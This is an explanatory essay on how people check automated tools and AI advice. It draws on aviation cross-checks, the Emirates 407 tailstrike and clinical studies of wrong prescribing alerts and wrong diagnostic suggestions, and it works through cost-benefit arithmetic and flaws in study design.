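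The objection is much more damaging to accident reports. According to Aerossurance, British investigators reviewed railway track-worker accidents and incidents since 2005 and classified 75% of them under "complacency and over familiarity". Investigators who know that something went wrong can nearly always find a check that would have prevented it. They seldom know how often the same people skipped that check when nothing went wrong, or how many other checks those people were making instead.

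Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, recommended in 2012 that investigators stop using the word "complacency" and ask instead whether the person missed the risk or saw it and thought it small enough to accept. This question is more useful to a hospital because the two cases need different remedies. A doctor who doesn't know how often the software is wrong needs to be told, but one who knows and has no time to check needs a quicker check or fewer patients.

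### When a check is worth its cost

Lee and See observed that trust takes the place of supervision where people can't practically observe everything. A tool that people had to check as thoroughly as if they were doing the work themselves would save them little. So how much checking is enough? A simple rule is that a check is worthwhile if

error rate × share of errors a check catches × harm > cost of checking

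where harm is the average harm from an error that gets through.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doctor's check takes three minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that an error causes harm equivalent to 200 minutes of staff time on average (most wrong doses do little damage, but a few do a great deal). If the software is wrong for 2% of orders, each check prevents harm worth 0.02 × 0.80 × 200 = 3.2 minutes, slightly more than the time it takes. If the error rate is 1%, a check prevents only 1.6 minutes' worth of harm and is not worth making.

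| Error rate | Errors in 1,000 orders | Caught by checking every order | Harm prevented | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 3,200 minutes | 3,000 minutes |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 1,600 minutes | 3,000 minutes |

The break-even point is an error rate just under 1.9%. A doctor who followed the rule exactly would check every order while the software was wrong 2% of the time, and stop completely when an update halved its error rate. The number of errors reaching patients would then rise from four per 1,000 orders to ten. Under the rule, this is not complacency, because the doctor has saved 3,000 minutes that she can spend on other patients. But the hospital's records would show more harm from wrong doses after the tool improved.

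Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how many errors the check catches and how long it takes. If the doctor is tired and catches only 70% of errors, checking is no longer worthwhile even at an error rate of 2%, because three minutes of work prevents only 2.8 minutes of harm on average. If the software showed the date of the blood test beside the dose, a check would take half a minute and be worthwhile down to an error rate of about 0.3%.

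#### Unknown error rates

The rule assumes that the doctor knows how often the software is wrong. She usually has to estimate this from experience, and Lee and See noted that people's trust can be too coarse to reflect real differences in what a tool can do. Few doctors could tell software that is wrong 1% of the time from software that is wrong 2% of the time, yet in the example that difference determines whether they should check.

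It takes many checks to learn whether a tool's error rate is below the break-even point. A doctor who checks 100 orders from software with a 2% error rate, and catches 80% of errors, has about a one in five chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the break-even point, she would need to check about 200 orders without finding an error. Even then, an update could change the error rate the next day.

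A doctor has good reason to make some checks that the rule advises against. A check may prevent an error, but it also helps her judge how good the software is. If she stops checking completely, she loses her main way of noticing if it gets worse. A hospital can estimate the error rate more easily than one doctor can, by having a pharmacist check a random sample of orders and telling the doctors the result.

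#### Errors that cluster

Software with a low average error rate can still be dangerous for some patients. Suppose it makes ten errors in 1,000 orders, and six of them affect the 50 patients whose kidney function is changing quickly. The error rate for these patients is 12%, so each three-minute check prevents harm worth 19.2 minutes. For the other 950 patients, the rate is about 0.4%, and a check prevents harm worth less than one minute. The doctor should check all of the first group and very few of the second, but if she applied the rule knowing only the average of 1%, she would check nobody.

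Errors can also cluster in time. If a fault in the laboratory's computer stops new blood tests from reaching the prescribing software, a tool that has been right for months may give many wrong doses in one afternoon. The last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment simulated a sudden breakdown like this, and the people who were used to constant automation coped worst.

#### Harm to someone else

The doctor spends three minutes checking, but it is the patient who is harmed if a bleed is missed. A doctor who counted only the consequences for herself, such as extra work and a possible complaint, might put the harm at 50 minutes instead of 200. Checking would then be worthwhile for her only if the software were wrong more than 7.5% of the time. Most doctors care about their patients far more than this, but under pressure, the patients waiting now are easier to keep in mind than a small chance that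 one of them will be harmed later.

Hospitals and software companies also affect how often doctors check. A hospital that gives each doctor more patients makes a three-minute check harder to fit in, and a company that puts the blood test two screens away makes every check slower. Both save money by doing so, while patients bear most of the harm. If doctors then check less, they may be responding sensibly to the time they have, which is close to Moray and Inagaki's point about poor design.

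## How pilots check automated systems

Airline procedures set out what the crew must check, when, and which pilot does it. Pilots therefore have less discretion than doctors, who usually decide for themselves whether to look up a dose. A wrong figure can still get through several checks in a row if they all depend on one source or if one distraction disrupts them all.

### Cross-checking as a procedure

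When one pilot enters something important into the automation, such as a new altitude, the other confirms it. When they change what the autopilot is doing, both should check the display to see whether the autopilot is in the mode they intended. A mode is the rule the autopilot is following, such as holding an altitude or descending along a programmed path. Before take-off, the crew compares the calculated figures with another source.

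Suppose a pilot types the wrong weight into a take-off calculator and copies the resulting speeds onto paper. Her colleague then enters them into the aircraft's flight computer, and they compare the computer with the paper. This check would reveal a copying mistake but not the wrong weight, because both sets of speeds came from the same calculation. To find that error, they have to compare the weight in the calculator with a separate source, such as the loadsheet, which lists the aircraft's weight including fuel, passengers and cargo.

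Comparing the flight computer with the loadsheet can catch a typing mistake, but not a mistake in the loadsheet itself. If ground staff leave a cargo container off the loadsheet, a flight computer that uses its figures will be wrong too. Two pilots can also confirm an altitude that they both misheard.

Degani and Wiener watched crews use checklists and found that pilots often gave the correct response as soon as they heard an item, without looking at the setting. This is easier to do when the response is "checked" or "set" than when the pilot has to read out the actual value.

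### What Boeing 747 pilots looked at

Pilots have to read the mode display because the autopilot doesn't always do what they meant it to, and it sometimes changes mode by itself. For example, when an aircraft reaches the altitude the crew selected, the autopilot switches from climbing to holding that altitude.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) studied how 20 experienced airline pilots monitored the automation in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles with real airline checklists, instructions from air traffic control and several events that tested their monitoring (Mumaw, 2000). The researchers recorded the pilots' actions and eye movements and examined how well they understood the automation.

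The pilots looked at basic flight information much more than at the displays showing the automation's settings. They often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves or to notice when the automation changed mode on its own. Sometimes they looked at the mode display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

Watching speed and altitude makes some sense because they show what the aircraft is doing, so a pilot will eventually notice the effects of a wrong mode. But the mode display also shows what the aircraft is going to do, so a pilot who reads it can catch the mistake earlier.

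Mumaw asked whether monitoring fails because pilots scan the instruments badly or because they don't know what to expect from the automation. The study found that gaps in pilots' understanding contributed to these failures, as did displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to see. Telling pilots to look more often would not fix either problem.

Eye movements are an imperfect measure of checking. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, point out that an operator may be aware of information she never looked at directly. In a cockpit, a colleague may have read it aloud. In the 747 study, the pilot who wasn't flying also acted partly as an experimenter, so the results show how well one pilot monitors. An ordinary crew might do better.

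Twenty pilots is also a small sample. If ten of them missed a mode change, the true share among similar pilots could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) also used 20 airline pilots to test whether people notice a gradual engine failure or a build-up of ice sooner when they fly by hand. The same pilots flew both by hand and with automation, so differences in skill between pilots matter less.

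### False messages and false memories

*Automation Bias* reports a 1998 simulator study in which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots opportunities to make both omission and commission errors. The pilots flew "glass cockpits", which have computer displays in place of most dials. This research appears to be the source of Aviation Today's account that virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false engine-fire message.

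When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot who shut down a healthy engine could therefore sincerely report that other instruments had confirmed the fire. It isn't clear whether such pilots misread the instruments at the time or formed a false memory later, but in either case an airline can't rely on asking pilots whether they checked.

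The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only when they went back over the data, and it may not mean that feeling accountable makes pilots check. Careful pilots may feel more responsible, or pilots who caught the errors may have found it easier to say they felt responsible.

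All the pilots had experience with automated aircraft, but it did not prevent these errors. This is consistent with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that experts become complacent too.

To test whether pilots would miss the same problems without automation, Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated flight for *Automation*, a report for NASA. Half of them had an automated aid that signalled when to respond to events. Across 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that their other instruments were always right.

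| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't report, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aid still improved their performance overall because it was right so often.

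On average, the students thought the aid reported about 81% of events, when it actually reported 94%. But they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, even though they could have checked them against instruments they knew to be accurate. A researcher who only asked the students how reliable the aid was would probably have concluded that they were too sceptical of it, and would not have learned that they were checking it badly.

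### Emirates flight 407

On the night of 20 March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340 carrying 257 passengers took off from Melbourne for Dubai using performance figures for an aircraft about 100 tonnes lighter. Its tail struck the runway, and it left the ground only after passing the runway's end. It hit a light and several antennas before climbing away, and later landed safely. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's official report, *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), reconstructs the crew's preparations partly from the cockpit voice recorder.

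The crew calculated the take-off figures on a laptop that had no connection to the aircraft's systems, so they had to type in the weight by hand. The flight computer showed 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add a tonne for last-minute changes and enter 362.9, but he entered 262.9, probably because he pressed the 2 instead of the 3 beside it. The investigators later ran both weights through one of the aircraft's laptops:

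| Result | For 262.9 tonnes | For 362.9 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which to raise the nose | 145 knots | 161 knots |
| Temperature entered to reduce thrust | 74°C | 43°C |
| Flap setting | 1+F | 3 |
| Green dot speed | 225 knots | 265 knots |

Airliners often take off with less than full thrust to reduce engine wear. On an Airbus, the crew reduces thrust by entering a temperature higher than the real one. The higher the temperature entered, the lower the thrust. Green dot speed is the speed at which the aircraft flies most efficiently with its flaps and wheels up. It depends only on weight and altitude, so it is a good test of whether the laptop used for takeoff calculations has the right weight.

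#### Why the checks failed

The airline's procedures included five checks that could have caught the wrong weight. The crew also made a sixth check, the third in this table, which could not have caught it:

| Check | Could it reveal the wrong weight? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Captain silently checks the laptop entries | Yes | He was probably distracted |
| Both pilots compare the weights in the laptop and flight computer aloud | Yes | They left it out |
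| Captain reads the speeds and settings from the flight computer, and first officer compares them with the flight plan | No, both came from the laptop | The figures matched |
| Both silently compare the flight computer's weight with the one on the flight plan | Yes | They missed the error, if they did the check |
| First officer reads both weights aloud | Yes | He "corrected" the wrong one |
| Captain compares the two green dot speeds | Yes | He accepted a 40-knot difference |

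The captain had the laptop for about half a minute before he started copying its results into the flight computer. During that time, both pilots replied to an unrelated comment from someone else in the cockpit. The first officer was also preparing to confirm their departure route with air traffic control, and the pilots had just discussed a confusing part of it. The ATSB suggests that the captain may have lost his place and resumed after the step where the pilots should have compared the weights aloud.

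Skilled people are surprisingly prone to forgetting routine steps. Dismukes describes accidents in which very experienced pilots forgot a step they had carried out on thousands of flights. After an interruption, a pilot has to remember that something is left to do, and there may be no reminder in the cockpit.

The fifth check came closest to working. The first officer correctly read 361.9 tonnes from the flight computer, then turned to the flight plan, where he had written 262.9. He said 326.9 and immediately changed it to 362.9. He assumed he had miscopied the figure from the laptop, so he changed the first 2 on the flight plan to a 3.

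He had found the error but explained it away, and in doing so he removed the evidence. The captain heard two weights that agreed. He had to check the take-off weight against the loadsheet, but the procedure didn't specifically require him to refer to the laptop's weight on his own copy of the flight plan. If either pilot had gone back to the laptop, he would have seen 262.9. (Swapping digits is easy to do. Ballard (2021), in *A340 Tailstrike Melbourne Airport*, an ATSB investigator's presentation on the accident, gives the number of passengers as 275.)

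The first officer later believed that he had altered the figure, but he remembered when only after listening to the recording. Without it, the investigators might never have learned how this check failed.

The last check was supposed to reveal any difference of more than two knots between the green dot speeds from the laptop and the flight computer. The captain had read out 225 from the laptop, and the first officer had answered "checked", though he did not remember comparing it with anything. When the first officer read out 265 from the flight computer about a minute later, the captain hesitated and said "yes". The captain may have been relying on memory, since the flight plan had no set place for the figure and he usually wrote it on a separate piece of paper. Both speeds also began with 2 and ended with 5, and he was probably looking for a small difference in the last digit.

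The airline's instructions had another flaw, although it didn't cause this accident. They let the captain take the first green dot speed from a handbook instead of the laptop. The handbook is an independent source, but comparing it with the flight computer doesn't test the laptop. If the captain had looked up the correct weight in the handbook, the speed would have matched the flight computer's, and the laptop's error would have remained.

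#### Would the figures have looked wrong?

An experienced pilot might expect to notice a 100-tonne error. The first officer did think the temperature looked high and meant to look into it, but other tasks distracted him, and he believed later checks would catch any mistake.

The figures were not obviously absurd. The four pilots on board, including two relief pilots, also flew smaller Airbus types and had seen take-off weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes in the previous two months. All four had seen figures very similar to the wrong ones on this type of aircraft. The captain and first officer said that such figures had become "just numbers".

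Most of the weight errors the first officer had seen before were small, so he usually concentrated on the rightmost digits. This habit suited small errors, but not the much more dangerous one he had just made. The crew also expected the two weights to differ slightly because of the extra tonne, which made the error harder to notice.

The crew did not notice the slow acceleration until the aircraft was near the end of the runway. The cockpit had no display of acceleration, and it varies a great deal between normal take-offs. On the aircraft's previous flight, its peak acceleration had been 44% lower than on the flight before, although it was only 8% heavier. (ATSB gives the difference as about 80%, but its own measurements, 0.317 g and 0.176 g, imply 44%.)

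#### Trust in the laptop and in each other

The captain told investigators that, in his experience, the laptop's figures were "always right". Both pilots also trusted the checking process, because they had seen it catch errors, and believed that another crew member would find any mistake. A pilot who expects four more checks after his own may take less care over it.

The better-supported explanation for the accident is that talk, radio calls and paperwork interrupted the pilots' checks. There isn't enough evidence to conclude that too much trust in the software caused it, because nobody measured the pilots' trust beforehand, and they described it after they knew what had happened. Many other pilots probably trust the same software as much and take off safely every day. The pilots also weren't rushing to leave on time, since the aircraft left the gate seven minutes early.

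Such interruptions make a series of checks much weaker than it appears. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five checks misses 5% of errors on a normal departure, but 80% on the one departure in 20 when the cockpit is very distracting. Each check then misses 8.75% of errors on average. If the checks failed independently at that rate, about one error in 195,000 would get past all five. But because they tend to fail on the same departures, about one in 61 would.

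After the accident, Emirates began requiring two pilots to calculate the take-off figures separately, on different laptops. This should catch almost any typing mistake, because two people are unlikely to make the same one. It would not catch a wrong weight that both pilots copied from the flight computer.

### How often cross-checks fail

Investigators usually study flights on which every check failed, so accident reports contain little evidence of how often checks succeed. An ATSB research study found 31 cases of wrong take-off figures in the 20 years to mid-2009, but it counted only reported or investigated cases. In a French survey of pilots at one airline, half of the crews who replied had experienced errors in their take-off figures or settings. Such errors therefore seem fairly common, although few lead to an accident.

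The French researchers also concluded that checks could be ineffective because they confirm that a pilot has entered a value, not that the value is right. In a similar accident in Auckland in 2003, the first officer of a Boeing 747 wrote down 247,400 kilograms instead of 347,400, and the crew worked out the take-off speeds from the wrong weight. The flight computer had the correct weight and showed the crew the speeds it had calculated, but the captain followed procedure and replaced them with the crew's figures. The computer accepted the change without a warning, although the speeds differed by about 20 knots.

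Observers on ordinary flights can give a fairer picture, because they don't choose flights by outcome. Thomas, Petrilli and Dawson (2004) found that crews detected fewer than half of their own errors, and that checklists and similar defences detected only 0.8%. Many of the errors were presumably trivial, so this doesn't mean crews miss half of the dangerous ones.

They also found that the pilot who had not made an error could detect it more easily, which supports having a second pilot check. But Sarter and Alexander found that the pilot who made a slip, such as pressing the wrong key, was more likely than the other pilot to notice it. Their data came from pilots' own incident reports, which can't include slips that nobody noticed. The observers could count errors that neither pilot had noticed, so their evidence is probably the better guide to what a second pilot adds.

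## Clinicians and wrong advice

Clinicians often follow a tool's wrong advice, and they seldom look up a drug that the software should have flagged but didn't. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which researchers recorded only the final decision, so it is hard to tell whether people checked badly, didn't check at all or lacked the knowledge to see the mistake. The e-prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues is more informative because their software logged every time someone opened a drug reference.

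### Looking up the drug

The participants were 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees at Australian universities. Each scenario gave them a short history of a fictional patient and a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe. One drug on every list was dangerous for that patient, and the students had to leave out any drug they thought was a mistake. They worked under three conditions:

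- No alerts: the software did no checking, and the students knew this.
- Correct alerts: the software warned about the dangerous drug and nothing else.
- Wrong alerts: the software gave no warning about the dangerous drug but warned about a safe one.

Each student prescribed from one short list and one long list under each condition, for 240 scenarios per condition. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and had instructed them to always double-check the alerts against the built-in reference and believe the reference if the two disagreed.

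| Condition | Opened the reference for the dangerous drug | Prescribed the dangerous drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| Correct alerts | 44.2% | 8.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 15.4% | 77.1% |

(The two figures of 47.1% are the same by coincidence.)

When the software wrongly flagged a safe drug, students opened the reference for that drug 48.9% of the time. They therefore looked up a flagged drug about half the time, whether or not the alert was right, but seldom looked up the dangerous drug when the software failed to flag it. They still checked, but the alerts mostly determined which drugs they looked up. Alerts also reduced the share of time they spent reading. In scenarios where they opened at least one reference, reading took up 34% of their time without alerts, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones.

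Students who opened the relevant reference made fewer errors, but still a lot of them:

| Situation | Error rate after opening the reference | Error rate without opening it |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts: dangerous drug on the list | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Wrong alerts: dangerous drug not flagged | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Wrong alerts: safe drug flagged | 45.9% | 82.8% |

The last two rows also match by chance. A pharmacist had confirmed that each reference contained the information students needed to spot the mistake, so nearly half of the students who opened the right page after a wrong alert either did not take in that information or did not believe it.

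#### Why wrong alerts caused so many errors

Wrong alerts raised the share of students who prescribed the dangerous drug by 30 percentage points, from 47.1% to 77.1%. Fewer look-ups explain only part of this. Suppose that students with wrong alerts had opened the reference as often as students without alerts, and that everything else had stayed the same. Their error rate would then have been

0.471 × 45.9% + 0.529 × 82.8% = 65.4%

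which is about 12 points lower than it was. The other 18 points arose because students made more errors whether or not they opened the reference.

Without alerts, 42.5% of the students who didn't open the reference avoided the dangerous drug anyway, presumably because they already knew that it was dangerous. With wrong alerts, only 17.2% did. The same students took part in both conditions, so they had not become less knowledgeable. They probably thought less about drugs that the software had not flagged. In a separate analysis of the same experiment, students who missed the dangerous drug reported less mental effort than those who caught it. (This calculation is rough, because students who chose to open a reference may already have been suspicious.)

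The design of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. Every list contained exactly one dangerous drug, so a student who had just removed a wrongly flagged drug might have thought she had found it and stopped looking. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that putting a false alert and a missing alert in the same scenario makes it hard to separate their effects. But something similar could happen on a ward. If the software warned our doctor about a harmless painkiller on the same order as the enoxaparin, she might deal with the painkiller and sign the rest.

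#### Whether the alerts were still worth having

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the original report of the experiment, found that correct alerts reduced students' prescribing errors from 320 without alerts to 132, while wrong alerts increased them to 597. Each condition had 360 scenarios. The counts cover every prescribing error, including slips unrelated to the alerts. They also include some scenarios with an interruption, which Lyell and colleagues left out of their analysis of checking.

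Correct alerts thus prevented 188 errors and wrong alerts added 277. Software that gave correct alerts in a share p of scenarios would reduce errors overall if

188 × p > 277 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 60%. A hospital could therefore have many errors caused by its software and still be right to keep it. This calculation counts all errors equally, though, and leaving out a safe drug usually does less harm than prescribing a dangerous one.

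#### Differences between students

Eleven students never opened a reference, and 34 opened at least one in every scenario. But differences between students accounted for only 23% of the variation in the share of time they spent reading references. The rest varied from one scenario to the next. Even a perfect measure of each student's habits could therefore correlate with that share in a single scenario at no more than about 0.48 (the square root of 0.23). A trust score measures those habits far less directly, which is another reason to expect it to predict checking poorly.

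The students had no time limit, no other patients and no real patient to harm. The software was also wrong in half of the scenarios where it gave alerts. Experienced doctors know more drugs by heart, so they might open the reference less often and still catch more mistakes. The experiment cannot establish how often doctors on a ward miss errors, but it shows that a missing alert can lead people to overlook errors they would otherwise have found.

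### Reading images with a wrong suggestion

Image-reading studies usually measure whether doctors reach the right diagnosis, not what they look at. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, which helps decide whether a woman needs a biopsy. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them and made some wrong.

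| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the tool's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced group did about twice as well as the others, but it had only five people and still got more cases wrong than right. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the tool got right would conclude that experience made no difference.

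Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether doctors treat advice differently when they think it comes from a machine. Radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine received written advice, some of it inaccurate, while diagnosing chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system.

Radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the other doctors, who had less training in reading X-rays, did not. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses worse regardless of the label. A radiologist could therefore think poorly of AI advice in general and still be misled by a particular piece of it. The result also suggests that some of what researchers call automation bias is a more general tendency to follow advice. The average does not describe everyone well, because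 substantial groups of both radiologists and other doctors repeatedly followed inaccurate advice.

Doctors also follow wrong computer readings when treating real patients, not just in experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. The software was much older than today's image readers.

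### Why dermatologists followed so little advice

Küper and colleagues (2025) got a very different result when they tested 223 dermatologists who classified skin lesions with help from an AI tool. According to a summary of *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, when the dermatologists' first answer was wrong and the tool's was right, they switched to the tool's answer only 10% of the time on average. When they were right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time.

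This protected the dermatologists from most of the tool's mistakes, but it also meant they missed most of its help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dermatologist classifies 70% of lesions correctly on her own and that the tool classifies 85% correctly, whether or not she does. Out of 1,000 lesions, she gets 300 wrong. The tool gets 255 of these right, and she corrects about 26 after seeing its advice. She gets the other 700 right, but the tool gets 105 of them wrong, and she changes about 15 of her correct answers to match it. She finishes with 711 right, compared with 700 without the tool and 850 for the tool alone.

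Several differences between the studies could explain why these dermatologists depended on advice so little.

#### Expertise

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found that experts may gain less from AI support than other clinicians do, though the results were mixed. Küper's dermatologists were working in their own specialty, and those with more medical experience relied on the AI less. Dratsch's most experienced radiologists were also specialists, but wrong suggestions still often misled them.

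#### Answering before seeing the advice

Following a tool's advice is easier for a radiologist who sees it along with the mammogram than for a dermatologist who has already committed to an answer and would have to change her mind.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten radiology residents read mammograms from 112 examinations without AI. Four weeks later, the residents saw the same images again, with the AI's findings and their own earlier answers. Although they had only 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging, they changed their BI-RADS category in just 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%).

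Inexperienced readers therefore don't always follow AI. However, the low rate of change doesn't show that they resist wrong advice. The AI presumably agreed with many of the residents' first answers, leaving them nothing to change, and the researchers did not plant any errors. The residents' changes were mostly improvements. Of the breasts that two experts judged suspicious, the share that residents identified rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from looking a second time, since no group read the images twice without AI for comparison.

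#### How researchers count

The studies also measure responses to wrong advice differently. Küper's measure includes only cases where the dermatologist's first answer was right. Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong answer after a wrong suggestion, including those the radiologist would have got wrong anyway.

The choice of measure can make the same behaviour look much worse. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time on her own, and wrong advice changes 14% of her right answers and none of her wrong ones. On Küper's measure, the advice misleads her 14% of the time. If a researcher counts all her wrong answers instead, the figure is 40%, because she is right in only 60% of the cases with wrong advice (0.70 × 0.86). This difference makes the dermatologists look more resistant than they were, though it is too small to explain the whole gap between them and the radiologists.

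#### The cost of each mistake

Doctors may also give more weight to advice that would do less harm if it were wrong. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey of dermatologists about disagreements with AI. If they thought a lesion was benign and the AI suggested cancer, 76% said they would be more likely to do a biopsy. If they suspected cancer and the AI suggested a benign lesion, 73% said they would be no less likely to do one.

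These are stated intentions, but the reasoning is sensible because an unnecessary biopsy is usually much less harmful than a missed melanoma. If dermatologists act on them, a tool's false reassurance might do little harm to their patients, while its false alarms might lead to many extra biopsies. Averaging the effects of both kinds of wrong advice would hide this difference.

### Lower trust and frequent acceptance

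Few studies of clinical AI compare what people report with what they do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 explicitly measured trust, 41 of them mainly through self-reports. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) recorded both trust and decisions.

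The 68 participants, 59 nurses and nine physicians, came from a paid online panel. Each read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of these three ratings. Participants then found out whether the recommendation was right, and gained or lost ten points depending on their decision. Ten of the 21 recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong.

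| Recommendation | Accepted | Rejected or not answered |
|---|---|---|
| Right (680) | 568 (83.5%) | 112 (16.5%) |
| Wrong (748) | 374 (50.0%) | 374 (50.0%) |

Participants' trust scores were 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, after adjustment for other differences such as how hard the case seemed. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that lower trust in wrong advice does not necessarily mean that users will reject it. That may be true, but these averages would be the same if every participant had acted exactly in line with her trust.

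Suppose participants accepted every recommendation they rated 5.2 and rejected every one they rated 2.9. Half the wrong recommendations would score 5.2 and half 2.9, for an average of 4.05. Of the right ones, 83.5% would score 5.2 and the rest 2.9, for an average of 4.82. The difference is 0.77, the same as in the study, even though no participant in the example accepted advice they distrusted.

To find a gap between trust and behaviour, the researchers would need to compare each participant's trust rating with their decision on the same case. They acknowledge they did not test this link. Their trust score would also be poorly suited to this comparison, because one of its three questions asks how likely the person is to act on the recommendation. Participants answered that question on the same screen as the decision, so most of them would presumably give matching answers.

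#### A tool that was wrong more often than right

The tool in the study was right only 48% of the time, and participants saw its mistakes as they went along. Someone who rejected all of its advice would have made the right decision 52% of the time. Participants were right 66% of the time, so they could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent. But few clinicians would keep using a tool this unreliable, and the study can't show how they would treat rare mistakes by a tool that is right 95% of the time.

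How plausible a mistake looks probably matters as well. Only 28 of 68 participants accepted the first wrong recommendation, although all of them had seen four right ones before it, so a good record alone was not enough to make most of them careless. Trust had also dropped sharply on that case before participants learned that the recommendation was wrong. In one of the two sets of cases, the average fell from 5.38 to 3.56. The mistake was probably easy to see, unlike the double dose of enoxaparin.

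#### Missing answers

Half of the participants had 45 seconds for each case. They left 50 decisions unanswered, which the researchers counted as rejections. Without these, participants accepted 374 of 724 wrong recommendations (51.7%) and rejected 86 of 654 right ones (13.1%). The main result hardly changes, but counting unanswered decisions as rejections makes participants look more sceptical of good advice than they were. Among those with the time limit, excluding the unanswered decisions lowers the share of right recommendations rejected from 17.6% to 10.8%. In a hospital, running out of time also differs from rejecting the advice, because a doctor who does nothing may leave a wrong order in place.

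#### Acceptance is not a measure of checking

The participants had no blood test or drug reference to consult. They could check a recommendation only against the short case description and their own knowledge, and nurses don't usually make these diagnoses. Someone who accepted a wrong recommendation may have thought hard about it and still not known the answer.

The study also had no group that worked without advice, so it can't show how many participants would have made the same mistakes anyway. Lyell's students, for example, prescribed the dangerous drug 77% of the time with wrong alerts, but they also did so 47% of the time with no alerts. Without the second figure, readers might have blamed the software for all of the errors instead of fewer than half.

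Participants who said beforehand that they would like to use AI gave individual recommendations higher trust scores. Their general trust in AI had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for this intention and the other measures. If general trust predicts so little about how people rate a particular recommendation minutes later, a hospital shouldn't expect it to predict who will catch a particular mistake.

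Choudhury and colleagues are right to call this a pilot study. They drafted the cases with GPT-4, using a 2010 textbook as a reference, and only one clinical expert, a physician, reviewed them. Nobody verified the participants' professional licences.

### Wrong advice from language models

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial to test the effect of wrong advice, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with help from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received the model's ordinary advice. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

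Doctors who received ordinary advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The errors affected only half of the cases, so the drop in score on those cases was probably about twice as large, unless the wrong advice also made doctors doubt the good advice on the others.

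The training clearly did not make the doctors immune to wrong advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Both groups had advice from the model, so the trial compares wrong advice with mostly good advice rather than with no advice. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from the second group missing out on help, not from being misled. The prescribing experiment could separate these two effects because its students also worked without alerts.

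### Drafts that need correcting

Researchers know little about how well clinicians correct the notes and messages that AI tools draft for them. Strong and colleagues found only 11 studies of documentation and other administrative tools. A person had to review and sign off on the output in all 11, but the researchers mostly studied whether staff liked the tool and whether it fitted into their work. Only four of the studies measured the quality of the output against a correct answer.

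In one of these studies, specialists who assign billing codes to hospital records described the AI's suggestions as a "rough draft" that they had to validate and correct. That is reassuring, but checking codes is their whole job. A doctor who signs a note between two patients has less time to check it and may care more about the next patient than about the record.

The clearest evidence about AI drafts comes from patient messages. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors the researchers had added. The doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

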